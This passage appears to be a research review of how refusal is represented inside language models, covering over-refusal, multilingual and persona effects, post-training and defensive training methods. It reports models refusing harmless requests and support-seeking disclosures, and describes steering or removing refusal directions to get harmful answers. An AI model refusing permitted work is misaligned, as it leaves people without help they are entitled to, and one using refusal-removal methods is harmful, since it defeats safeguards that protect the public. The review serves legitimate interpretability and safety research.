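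Other evidence suggests that a model can represent harm accurately even when a harmless prompt contains alarming words. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* uses a version of XSTest in which the harmful and harmless prompts have similar wording. A classifier given only surface features scored 0.54, close to chance. A linear classifier trained on Llama 3.1 8B's activations scored 1.00, and one trained on part of Falcon-Mamba's activations scored 0.95. The models therefore contain the information needed to tell a violent request from one that only sounds violent, but these scores don't show whether refusal uses that information.

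Kompella and Mahajan provide a rough measure of how closely refusal follows harm in Sarvam-30B. Average values along the harm direction differed by at most 0.95 standard deviations between the model's refusals and its compliant replies. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, then at the largest difference a randomly chosen refusal would have a higher harm value than a randomly chosen compliant reply only about 75% of the time. If refusal were a noiseless readout of that value, the figure would be 100%.

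### Over-refusal depends on the task

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares refusals of requests that are harmful in themselves with refusals of legitimate tasks involving sensitive text. For example, a user might ask Llama 3.1 8B to identify the sentiment of a question about killing someone. The other legitimate tasks were translation, decoding ciphers and answering questions from supplied documents.

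Maskey and colleagues found that suppressing a single direction lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 68% to 20%, but had less effect on over-refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests. They also computed an over-refusal direction for each task by subtracting activations on answered requests from activations on refused ones, and these directions differed between tasks. Within each task, activations on over-refused requests stayed close to those on answered requests. They conclude that refusal of harmful requests is uniform across tasks, while over-refusal depends on the task.

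The average over-refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the harmful-request direction at layer 17. Both directions are computed by subtracting the same average for answered benign requests, which alone could produce a cosine of about 0.5, so this result doesn't show that they share much.

Either a switch or a readout could make over-refusal vary by task. On the switch view, the variation makes sense because a translation request and a cipher contain different cues. On the readout view, the model refuses whatever exceeds a threshold of harm. Most over-refused requests will exceed it only slightly, so they should lie close to the answered ones. Incidental differences between the prompts could then outweigh this small shift and make the directions for different tasks look unrelated, even if a small rise in harm caused every refusal.

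Measuring the model's harm value on the over-refused requests would help decide between these explanations, but Maskey and colleagues don't measure it separately. They trained a classifier to distinguish over-refusals from refusals of harmful requests, and it was highly accurate from the first layer, but they caution that it may have relied on wording because the two kinds of request came from different datasets.

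The word "harm" is also ambiguous in these tasks. A sentence may describe something harmful even though translating it would harm nobody. A model that refuses to translate it might represent the content correctly but fail to take the task into account. Its refusal would then reflect a concept of harm, but one that concerns the text rather than the consequences of helping.

### Recognizing a risk without refusing

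Goel and colleagues also tested whether models refuse disclosures of suicidal thoughts more often when the risk is stated in the prompt. They took posts from a Reddit support forum and added labels identifying suicidal thoughts or related themes. With the labels, explicit refusals by Phi-4-mini fell from 9.2% to 1.9%, and refusals of any kind by Llama 3.1 8B fell from 12.9% to 1.2%. If refusal rose with perceived risk, the labels should have increased refusals. The replies were no safer overall, since the share with at least one flagged problem rose in both models.

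The researchers also gave the models a response protocol written with clinicians. On a set of Reddit posts chosen to include many that Phi-4-mini had refused, the labels and protocol together had the following effect:

| Phi-4-mini's replies | Without guidance | With labels and protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Refused in any form | 35.3% | 1.7% |
| Named the risk of suicide or self-harm | 49.8% | 100% |

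The value along the refusal direction fell too, typically by two to four standard deviations across layers and datasets. When the researchers added this amount back, refusals rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but the model still named the risk in 99.8% of replies. Adding it back had no such effect in Llama.

So a model can acknowledge a risk and keep helping, and its refusals can change while that acknowledgment stays the same. But whether a reply names a risk is an imperfect measure of what the model represented before replying, especially when the protocol tells it to acknowledge the disclosure. A defender of the readout view could add that a user can be in danger without making a harmful request. Without guidance, the model may have mistaken some disclosures for requests for help with self-harm, and the labels and protocol may have corrected this.

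### The same request in another language

Translating a request changes its wording but mostly preserves its meaning. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) uses translation to measure harm recognition separately from refusal. In languages with little training text, models often answered harmful requests. A harmfulness score still distinguished harmful from harmless requests in several cases where models rarely refused. The paper attributes the failures to models representing harm but not acting on it.

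The results also fit the view that refusal reads out harm but receives a weaker signal in some languages. Harmfulness scores were smaller in lower-resource languages, and the researchers had to add more of the harm direction to maximize refusals. Suppose a harmful request has a harm value of 1.0 in English and 0.4 in Yoruba, harmless requests have a value of 0 in both, and the model refuses above 0.5. The value separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly in both languages, but the model refuses only in English. A test that ranks requests within one language would therefore show no problem with the model's recognition of harm, even though a weak harm value caused the failure to refuse in Yoruba.

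*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for languages with moderately little training text, but finds that the representation of harm itself deteriorates in the lowest-resource languages. Wang and colleagues had earlier attributed failures outside English to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests, but Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language they tested, according to *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026). Researchers may therefore disagree about whether models recognize harm in other languages partly because they tested different languages.

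### Persona

Changing a model's persona, the character it adopts in a conversation, can change whether it refuses the same request. Zhong and Li found that steering Llama 3.1 8B toward a compliant persona lowered its refusal rate on harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%, although more than half of the resulting replies were incoherent. The persona and refusal directions had a cosine of only −0.18, so the persona didn't simply cancel the refusal signal. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) finds that steering a model along a direction for its default assistant persona also changes how often it gives harmful replies.

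Zhong and Li conclude that the persona acts late in the network, after the model has computed whether to refuse. They added the persona at layer 20. In their clearest result, removing the persona component at that layer restored refusals to 96.8%, while removing a random direction at a later layer had no effect. But the first removal mostly undid their own intervention. Removing the component at layer 22 restored refusals to 85.9%, which is better evidence that it was responsible for the drop in refusals. The persona may still appear to act late partly because they added it late, and an ordinary conversation might establish a persona at a much earlier layer.

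If the persona acts late, the refusal direction could still be a readout of harm. The model would compute harm and set the refusal value accordingly, but the persona would then prevent that value from affecting the reply. In that case, refusal rates alone would understate how closely the refusal direction follows harm. To test this, researchers would have to measure the harm and refusal values in ordinary conversations that establish different personas.

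### Missing knowledge

Models also decline questions they can't answer, which are usually harmless. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced this kind of refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologized that it could find no record of him. Features for unfamiliar names had strengthened the "can't answer" features that are active by default. When they asked about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed those default features, and the model answered "Basketball".

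When the researchers tested this account by activating the known-answer features for Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport. But activating the unfamiliar-name features for Jordan was not enough to make it refuse. The researchers also generally had to activate features far more strongly than the original prompts did to get interesting effects, so the circuit they describe is probably incomplete.

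With this mechanism, too, refusal can fail to match what the model knows. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a well-known one that he didn't write. Known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because Claude recognized his name, and suppressing them eventually led Claude to refuse. Whether it refused therefore depended on whether the name was familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model knows the answer. Over-refusal could work similarly, with the model refusing a harmless request because it contains an alarming word.

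Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found some latents in Gemma 2 that are active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones. The entities included basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. In 100 questions about unknown entities, steering along the unknown-entity latent made the 2B chat model refuse nearly every time. The same steering could also make it refuse a question about a famous player. Removing that latent's direction greatly reduced refusals. The steering vector was about twice as large as the activations it modified, but random latents were tested at the same strength as a control. Effects were smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

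A lack of knowledge can cause refusals without any judgement of harm. If these refusals use the same direction as refusals of harmful requests, that direction can't be a readout of harm alone. If they use an entirely separate mechanism, they don't bear on what that direction represents.

### "I should not answer this"

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts, with each set sharing a topic and format. In each set, the models refused one prompt for lack of knowledge and another for safety, and answered a closely matched version of each. The researchers found a direction for each kind of refusal by subtracting the models' activations on the answered prompts from their activations on the matching refused prompts.

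Across three models and further-trained versions of them, the cosine similarity between the two refusal directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, between a quarter and halfway through the network. A shared baseline could explain the overlap among the 11 refusal directions that Joad and colleagues compared, but it can't explain this one, because each kind of refusal had its own control prompts. Features specific to safety or to uncertainty became prominent mainly in later layers. Son and colleagues conclude that the model computes the decision to refuse first and the specific reason afterwards.

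They also trained classifiers on one kind of refusal and tested them on the other:

| Classifier trained on | Accuracy on safety refusals | Accuracy on knowledge refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Safety refusals | 82–86% | 81–86% |
| Knowledge refusals | 58–63% | 95–96% |

A classifier trained to recognize safety refusals worked about equally well on knowledge refusals. This suggests that it had learned something broader than harm, such as that the model should not answer. The classifier trained on knowledge refusals seems to have learned something more specific, perhaps whether the subject is fictional.

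Another possible explanation is that the safety classifier succeeded on both kinds of refusal by detecting harm. The prompt topics included access to personal data and cybersecurity abuse, and one template asked how to find someone's phone number. Refusing to give a fictional person's number counts as a knowledge refusal, but the question may also look like a violation of privacy.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, avoid much of this problem by including questions that are merely ambiguous, such as "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?", which has more than one answer unless the question specifies the 2006 film. They computed separate directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and conflicts with human values, mainly in the small model Qwen3-4B. The three directions share a component, and steering along any one of them in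 the middle layers also affected how often the model declined the other kinds of question. Random vectors had no effect.

An ambiguous question about a film isn't harmful, so that component probably represents something broader than harm. It might represent a judgement that answering would be inappropriate, or a plan to withhold an answer. Steering alone can't distinguish these, because steering toward either would make the model decline. Son and colleagues found the overlap fairly early in the network, which is some evidence that the signal isn't tied only to the opening words of a refusal, but a plan to decline could also form that early.

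### Two readings of the mismatches

These cases support two interpretations. Refusal may be a switch with several inputs, which harm, alarming words and missing knowledge can each set. Or it may be a readout that is noisy or reads a broader concept than harm. If $h$ is harm, $s$ is an alarming word and $k$ is missing knowledge, a switch could compute

$$r = \max(0,\; a\,h + b\,s + c\,k - \theta)$$

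where $\theta$ is the threshold. A readout of a broader concept would first combine the same inputs into a judgement $q$ that it should not answer, then compute

$$r = \max(0,\; q - \theta)$$

If $q = a\,h + b\,s + c\,k$, both versions refuse exactly the same requests, so no number of refusals can distinguish them. They differ in whether the network uses $q$ for anything besides refusing.

The idea that refusal is a noisy readout of harm is easier to test. If refusal depends only on harm plus random error, two requests with the same harm value should be equally likely to be refused, whether or not they contain an alarming word. Researchers could match over-refused requests with ordinary ones on harm value and check whether the word still makes a difference. If it does, random error doesn't explain the over-refusal. They could also reword a request many times. Random errors should vary between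 versions, while an alarming word that acts as a cue should raise refusals in every version that contains it.

Matching requests on harm is imperfect because researchers can only estimate the model's harm value. If the estimate is imprecise, an alarming word may carry information about the true value that the estimate misses, and the word will then seem to affect refusal independently of harm. For a more convincing test, a researcher could copy the activations that represent the alarming word into a harmless request, hold the model's harm value fixed in later layers, and see whether the refusal value rises. If it rises under several measures of harm, the word probably affects refusal through something other than the harm value.

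To test for the broader concept, researchers could ask a model whether an assistant should answer a request, using neutral letters for the two options so that "No" can't double as a refusal. If refusal reads out that concept, the model will pick "shouldn't answer" for over-refused requests, even if it also labels them harmless. If it picks "should answer" and then refuses the request, refusal isn't following that judgement. Researchers could then raise the component shared by different kinds of refusal and check whether the model's choice changes along with its refusals.

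The broader concept, "should not answer", has to be measured separately from refusal. If it means whatever leads the model to refuse, every over-refusal counts as a correct readout, including one caused by the word "kill". A stronger test would give the model a new reason to decline. A developer could tell it that a harmless subject, such as refunds, is outside its role, and leave it to infer which requests that covers. If refusal reads out a general judgement about what to answer, a question about getting money back should raise the shared component even if it never uses the word "refund", and an unrelated question that contains the word should not.

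## How training connects refusal to harm concepts

A chat model learns most of its concepts in pretraining, when it predicts ordinary text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. This stage could build a new refusal signal, or it could strengthen or redirect one from pretraining. In either case, it could connect the signal to the model's existing concepts of harm or to cruder cues such as alarming words. Whether refusal is a readout or a switch depends on that connection, but most comparisons of models before and after post-training measure how new the signal is rather than what it is connected to.

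### OLMo-3 before and after post-training

The developers of OLMo-3 released checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training, so researchers can track how a direction forms. Reblitz-Richardson compared the three-dimensional moral subspace at 25 of these checkpoints with its form at the end of pretraining. The cosine similarity was already 0.869 after 1,000 training steps, and it rose to 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies, then rotated the subspace by about 41°, which lowered the cosine similarity to 0.757. Later post-training steps did not change it. A linear classifier detected moral content perfectly at every checkpoint, so fine-tuning seems to have moved this information without adding or removing any.

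Reblitz-Richardson also looked for an early form of refusal in the base model, before any post-training, by computing the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests at the decision position. This direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with the final refusal direction, though 95% of matched random directions fell below 0.070. Noise can't explain the low cosine, because directions computed from separate halves of the prompts were nearly identical. Across 13 checkpoints from the last stage of pretraining, the cosine stayed between 0.139 and 0.155, so the base direction wasn't approaching the final one. He concludes that post-training largely builds the refusal direction anew.

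He contrasts the 0.155 with the moral subspace's 0.999, but these figures cover different periods. The 0.999 measures how far the subspace had settled within pretraining, and the 0.155 measures what survived post-training. Comparing like with like gives a smaller contrast:

| | Cosine with its form at the end of pretraining, during pretraining | Cosine between base and chat models |
|---|---|---|
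| Moral subspace | 0.869 rising to 0.999 | 0.757 |
| Refusal-like direction | 0.93 rising to 1.0 | 0.155 |

The gap in the last column is still large. Some of it may arise because he averaged the moral directions over the words of a text but took the refusal direction from a template token. Little in a base model's training would lead it to store a decision at that token. Whether 0.155 counts as a weak precursor also depends on the control. For a different pair of directions at the decision position, his threshold for chance was 0.41, and by that standard the base model might contain no precursor.

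The final refusal direction overlapped less with the moral subspace than the base direction did, which may reflect refusal moving away from moral content, but the drop is hard to interpret. The base direction's overlap was slightly above the threshold for random directions (0.33 against 0.291), and the final direction's was below it (0.14 against 0.26). Reblitz-Richardson himself rejects such comparisons when activations use as few dimensions as they do at the chat model's decision position.

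### A new output can have old inputs

Even if post-training creates the refusal direction from scratch, the direction's value can depend entirely on concepts from pretraining. Let $d$ be the difference between harmful and harmless requests in the base model, scaled to length one. Suppose post-training changes one layer so that it writes along a new direction $r$, at a right angle to $d$, whenever some existing cue $q$ is present:

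$$x' = x + c\,q(x)\,r$$

If $q$ is 1 on the harmful requests and 0 on the harmless ones, the difference in the chat model becomes $d + c\,r$. Its cosine with the base model's difference is

$$\cos(d,\; d + c\,r) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + c^2}}$$

With $c = 6.4$, the cosine is about 0.155, the same as in OLMo-3. The cue $q$ could be a concept of harm that the model has had since early in pretraining, in which case refusal would be a pure readout, or it could be the presence of an alarming word. The cosine is the same in both cases as long as the two cues appear in the same prompts, so the checkpoint measurements give almost no evidence about which cue post-training connected to refusal.

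Anthropic hypothesizes this kind of connection in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with fine-tuning combining harm concepts learned in pretraining into a general feature that triggers refusal. In OLMo-3, the evidence about inputs to the refusal signal comes from patching experiments on the finished model, which traced part of the signal to harm.

### Base models that already refuse

Other models show more continuity between their base and chat versions. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. On average, the base models refused 48% of them, compared with 90% for the corresponding chat models. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests.

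These rates suggest that chat training did more than make the models more likely to refuse requests in general. In a logistic model, a uniform increase in the log-odds of refusal large enough to raise refusals of harmful requests from 48% to 90% would also raise refusals of harmless ones from 3% to about 23%. Refusals of harmless requests stayed at 3%, so training probably gave more weight to something that distinguishes the two kinds of request. That could be harm, but it could also be alarming words, which harmful requests in standard test sets tend to contain.

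To test whether base and chat models use the same signal, Kissane and colleagues extracted a refusal direction from each and added each direction to the base model's activations. Either direction raised the refusal rate on harmful requests above 88%. Removing the refusal direction from the base versions of Qwen and Gemma almost eliminated their refusals, as it does in chat models. The researchers conclude that chat training strengthened an existing mechanism in these two models.

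LLaMA 1 7B was different. The base model's refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. Steering with the base model's own refusal direction often produced what the researchers call incompetent refusals, in which the model claims not to understand the request or not to be able to help. Removing the direction did not stop the base model from refusing. The researchers suggest that chat training may have added new representations or mechanisms to this model.

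The difference may come from the models' pretraining data. LLaMA 1's web text predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, whereas the other two models could have learned from ChatGPT refusals posted online. Commenters on the work pointed out that developers also shape pretraining data. Google filtered unsafe text from Gemma 2's data, and the data for Qwen2, the successor to the Qwen model in the study, included synthetic text and examples of instructions. Base models like these have already had some of the training that researchers usually attribute to the chat stage. But LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model, which alone might explain the difference.

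ChatGPT's influence can't be the only source of these refusals. In a reply to the commenters, the researchers reported that Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public dataset, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labeled the speakers "User" and "Assistant". When the prompt described the assistant as helpful and polite, Pythia refused every request, though often by claiming that it couldn't help. One commenter suggested that a base model predicts what the character in the text would say, so its answers would show fewer scruples when the character is a henchman than when it is an assistant. If so, a model already learns to connect harm with refusal during pretraining, as part of learning how people in certain roles behave.

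The results from Qwen and Gemma are compatible with those from OLMo-3, because steering tests whether a direction causes refusal, while cosines measure how similar two directions are. Two directions can be far apart and still both cause refusal, as the cones of refusal directions show. Adding the chat version's refusal direction to the base version of OLMo-3 would allow a direct comparison. If the base version then refuses, its later layers could already turn that signal into a refusal before post-training began to use it.

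Successful transfer of a refusal direction from a chat model to a base model is mainly evidence about this last step, from the signal to the words of a reply. Base models refuse harmful requests about 16 times as often as harmless ones, which is evidence that pretraining also connects the signal to something about the request.

### Which refusal latents are new

To look for individual features that chat training adds, researchers can train one dictionary on two models at once. This tool is called a crosscoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that each latent has a single activation strength $z_j$ and two directions, one for each model:

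$$x_{\text{base}} \approx \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} \qquad x_{\text{chat}} \approx \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

If a latent's base direction has a length near zero, the latent helps to describe only the chat model, and researchers call it chat-only.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) shows that the "chat-only" label is often wrong. The usual training method penalizes long directions, so it can shrink a latent's base direction to zero even though the base model has the concept. It can also describe the base model's version of a concept with a different set of latents. To detect these errors, Minder, Dumas and colleagues calculate how much of each latent best fits the base model's activations and divide this by the amount that best fits the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model,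 and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. Most of the latents that the usual method labeled chat-only failed this check. A second method, which keeps only the most active latents instead of penalizing length, largely avoided the problem.

With the second method, Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13. Several of the chat-only latents related to refusal responded to different triggers. One was active on requests for harmful instructions. Another was active when a user expressed dislike of French people but inactive on a question about building a bomb. Others responded to questions about the model's own emotions or to false claims by the user. So post-training seems to have given this model several new signals for different reasons to refuse or object, which makes a single all-purpose switch less likely.

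About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly at the template tokens. The researchers also replaced selected parts of the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. Replacing activations only at the template tokens brought this hybrid's predictions about as close to the chat model's as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents they tested. This experiment covered chat behavior in general, but it is consistent with the finding in OLMo-3 that a new signal is written near the decision position.

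Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a latent that chat training created from an older one that has started to respond to different inputs. *SAE on activation differences* describes the boundary between shared and exclusive latents as blurry because the exclusive latents of one model often resemble those of the other. So a general latent for harmful instructions that looks new could be an old concept that now activates at template tokens. Even if it is completely new, the model may compute it from older concepts of particular harms.

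### Changing the connection

Zhao and colleagues found that further training that weakened refusal left models' representations of harmful requests almost unchanged. The refusal representation also changed little, so the training may have mainly changed how the refusal signal affects the reply.

Two defenses work in the opposite direction. HARC, the method from Chua and colleagues, trains a model to activate its harmfulness and refusal directions together on harmful requests. At selected layers, it measures the cosine $p_{\text{harm}}$ between the activation at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, and the cosine $p_{\text{ref}}$ between the activation at the decision position and the refusal direction. For a harmful request, the training penalty is

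$$L_h = \max(0,\; m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\; m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

which reaches zero once both cosines exceed a margin $m$. For a harmless request, the penalty is positive whenever either cosine is above zero. HARC applies the same penalties to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the reply, because a model sometimes represents its own output as harmful after failing to recognize the request. Two more terms reward refusing harmful requests in words and discourage any change in how the model answers harmless ones.

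Chua and colleagues tested the result on four kinds of adversarial prompt, which try to get harmful answers from a model by disguising or reframing a request. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples:

| Model | Training | Harmful answers to adversarial prompts | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 43.0% | 10.9% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% |
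| | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None added | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% |

The safe prompts here sound dangerous. HARC barely changed average scores on tests of general ability, but ordinary fine-tuning lowered them, most clearly in Qwen (from 0.714 to 0.630). Ordinary fine-tuning also made the models refuse more prompts of all kinds, while HARC made their refusals more selective, as one would hope if it connected refusal more closely to harm.

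It is less clear that HARC creates such a connection. Its penalty is the sum of two independent terms, one for each direction. A model could satisfy both terms even if alarming words raised the refusal value and the harm value had no effect on it. The harmfulness and refusal directions did become more similar in the trained layers, but that doesn't show that refusal depends on the harm value. HARC also trains late layers (25 to 28 of 32 in Llama), where it may already be largely determined whether the model will refuse. HARC includes a term that protects answers to harmless requests, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks, and this term could account for much of the difference in over-refusal. Patching the harm value before and after HARC training would show whether refusal had come to depend on it more.

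One result does suggest that the harm signal matters. HARC helped least with one type of prompt, which the models represented as harmless from the start. It lowered harmful answers only from 35% to 29% in Llama and from 41.7% to 34% in Qwen. Chua and colleagues explain that their method can amplify an existing recognition of harm but not create it. This resembles the readout view's prediction that refusal fails when the concept of harm doesn't apply. But these prompts also produced little refusal signal, so HARC had little of either signal to amplify.

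Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, address a different weakness, which is that losing one refusal direction is often enough to stop refusal even in models with several. They borrow the term "fail-closed" from engineering, where it describes a system that denies access when a part breaks. Each round of their training finds a direction that currently controls refusal, then trains the model to refuse harmful requests while that direction and all earlier ones are unavailable, so the model has to learn another way to refuse. A second training term keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

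Across five models, the average rate of harmful answers to six kinds of adversarial prompt fell to 1.6%, compared with 2.1% to 11.1% for four other defenses. The models complied with 88.5% of harmless prompts, more than under any of the other defenses but down from about 95% before training. Nearly all of that drop came from safe prompts that sound dangerous. Average compliance with these fell from 92% to 80%, even though the training data included examples of such prompts with helpful answers.

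Llama 3 8B still refused harmful requests after all ten directions found in training were removed, with harmful answers rising only from 0% to 1%. When training had blocked only the latest direction in each round, harmful answers rose to 97% in the same test. But only the first five directions were noticeably active on harmful requests. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds taught the model to refuse in ways that a linear direction doesn't capture.

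The directions have independent effects, but they may share a cause. If they all depend on one harm value, a request that the model fails to recognize as harmful will leave them all inactive. Some evidence suggests that their inputs differ. Two kinds of adversarial prompt lowered the model's alignment with the first two directions by 53% to 58%, but with the next three by only 25% to 45%. If all five scaled with one harm value, they should have fallen by about the same proportion. A threshold between harm and refusal could also produce unequal drops, so patching the harm value and measuring all five directions would be a better test.

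Reblitz-Richardson suggests a third target for training, the attention heads that write OLMo-3's refusal signal. The training would aim to make these heads respond to the moral directions that affect the model's judgments but not its refusals. It is an open question whether this would make refusals more robust.

### Teaching a model that something is harmful

None of these training studies changes what a model represents as harmful and then checks whether its refusals change too. That would be the most direct test of the connection, and the earlier example of a poisonous food additive suggests one way to run it.

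A researcher could train a chat model on short articles about several dozen additives, invented so that none appear in its earlier training data. The articles would independently vary whether the additive is poisonous to infants and whether the text uses alarming language. An alarming article about a safe additive might describe a poisoning scare that turned out to be false. A plainly worded article about a poisonous one might explain that it stops an infant's blood from carrying oxygen. No article would contain a conversation with an assistant or an example of refusal.

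The researcher would then ask the model for baby-food recipes containing each additive. The views predict different results:

| Articles about the additive | Readout of current harm concept | Switch set by alarming associations | Readout of an older copy of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous, alarming language | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |
| Poisonous, plain language | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
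| Safe, alarming language | Answers | Refuses | Answers |
| Safe, plain language | Answers | Answers | Answers |

The last column is for the model described earlier, whose refusals depend on an outdated copy of its harm values. A real model would probably be a mixture, and the design can measure the proportions. Suppose it refuses 80%, 50%, 40% and 10% of the requests in the four rows. On average, being poisonous then raises the refusal rate by 40 percentage points, and alarming language raises it by 30.

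The experiment would need several checks, most importantly that the model's harm value rises on recipes with the poisonous additives. If it doesn't, the experiment hasn't changed the concept and can't test its connection to refusal. If the harm value clearly rises but refusals don't, that would be evidence against a readout.

The researcher could check whether the model is just reacting to a poisonous additive's name by asking about a harmless use, such as in a wood varnish that no infant will touch. A model that judges the harm of the request should help with the varnish but object to the baby food. Repeating the training with the names reassigned among the four groups would rule out any effect of how a name sounds.

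If a parent unknowingly asks for a dangerous recipe, the model could sensibly refuse, or it could explain the danger and suggest a substitute. The researcher should therefore sort replies into refusals, warnings and plain compliance. Testing the same recipes with a well-known poison would show how the model responds to a danger it learned about long before the experiment. Further training can also weaken refusal in general, so the researcher should check that the model still refuses ordinary harmful requests as often as before.

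If refusals rise for the poisonous additives, the researcher can test whether the harm value causes them by replacing it with the value from a matching request about a safe additive. If the readout view is right, the refusals should then disappear.

Researchers could use OLMo-3's released checkpoints to teach the same facts to one copy of the model before post-training and to another copy afterward. Comparing the two would provide information that a single finished model can't. If safety training creates a lasting connection between refusal and the concept of harm, both copies should refuse. If it only connects refusal to what the model represented as harmful at the time, the first copy should refuse and the second should answer.

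The same design can be reversed to study over-refusal, using articles that show an activity is safe when the model wrongly represents it as dangerous. The model should stop refusing if its refusals depend on the activity's harm value, but keep refusing if the activity's name triggers them. The articles must not include helpful answers to users' questions, because those would directly teach the model to comply.

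An easier version would put the new fact in the prompt, for example in a safety notice above the recipe request. This needs no training, so researchers could run it on many models. But any alarming words in the notice could trigger a refusal. This version would also test whether refusal responds to information the model has just read, which it could do even if facts learned through training never affect the refusal signal.
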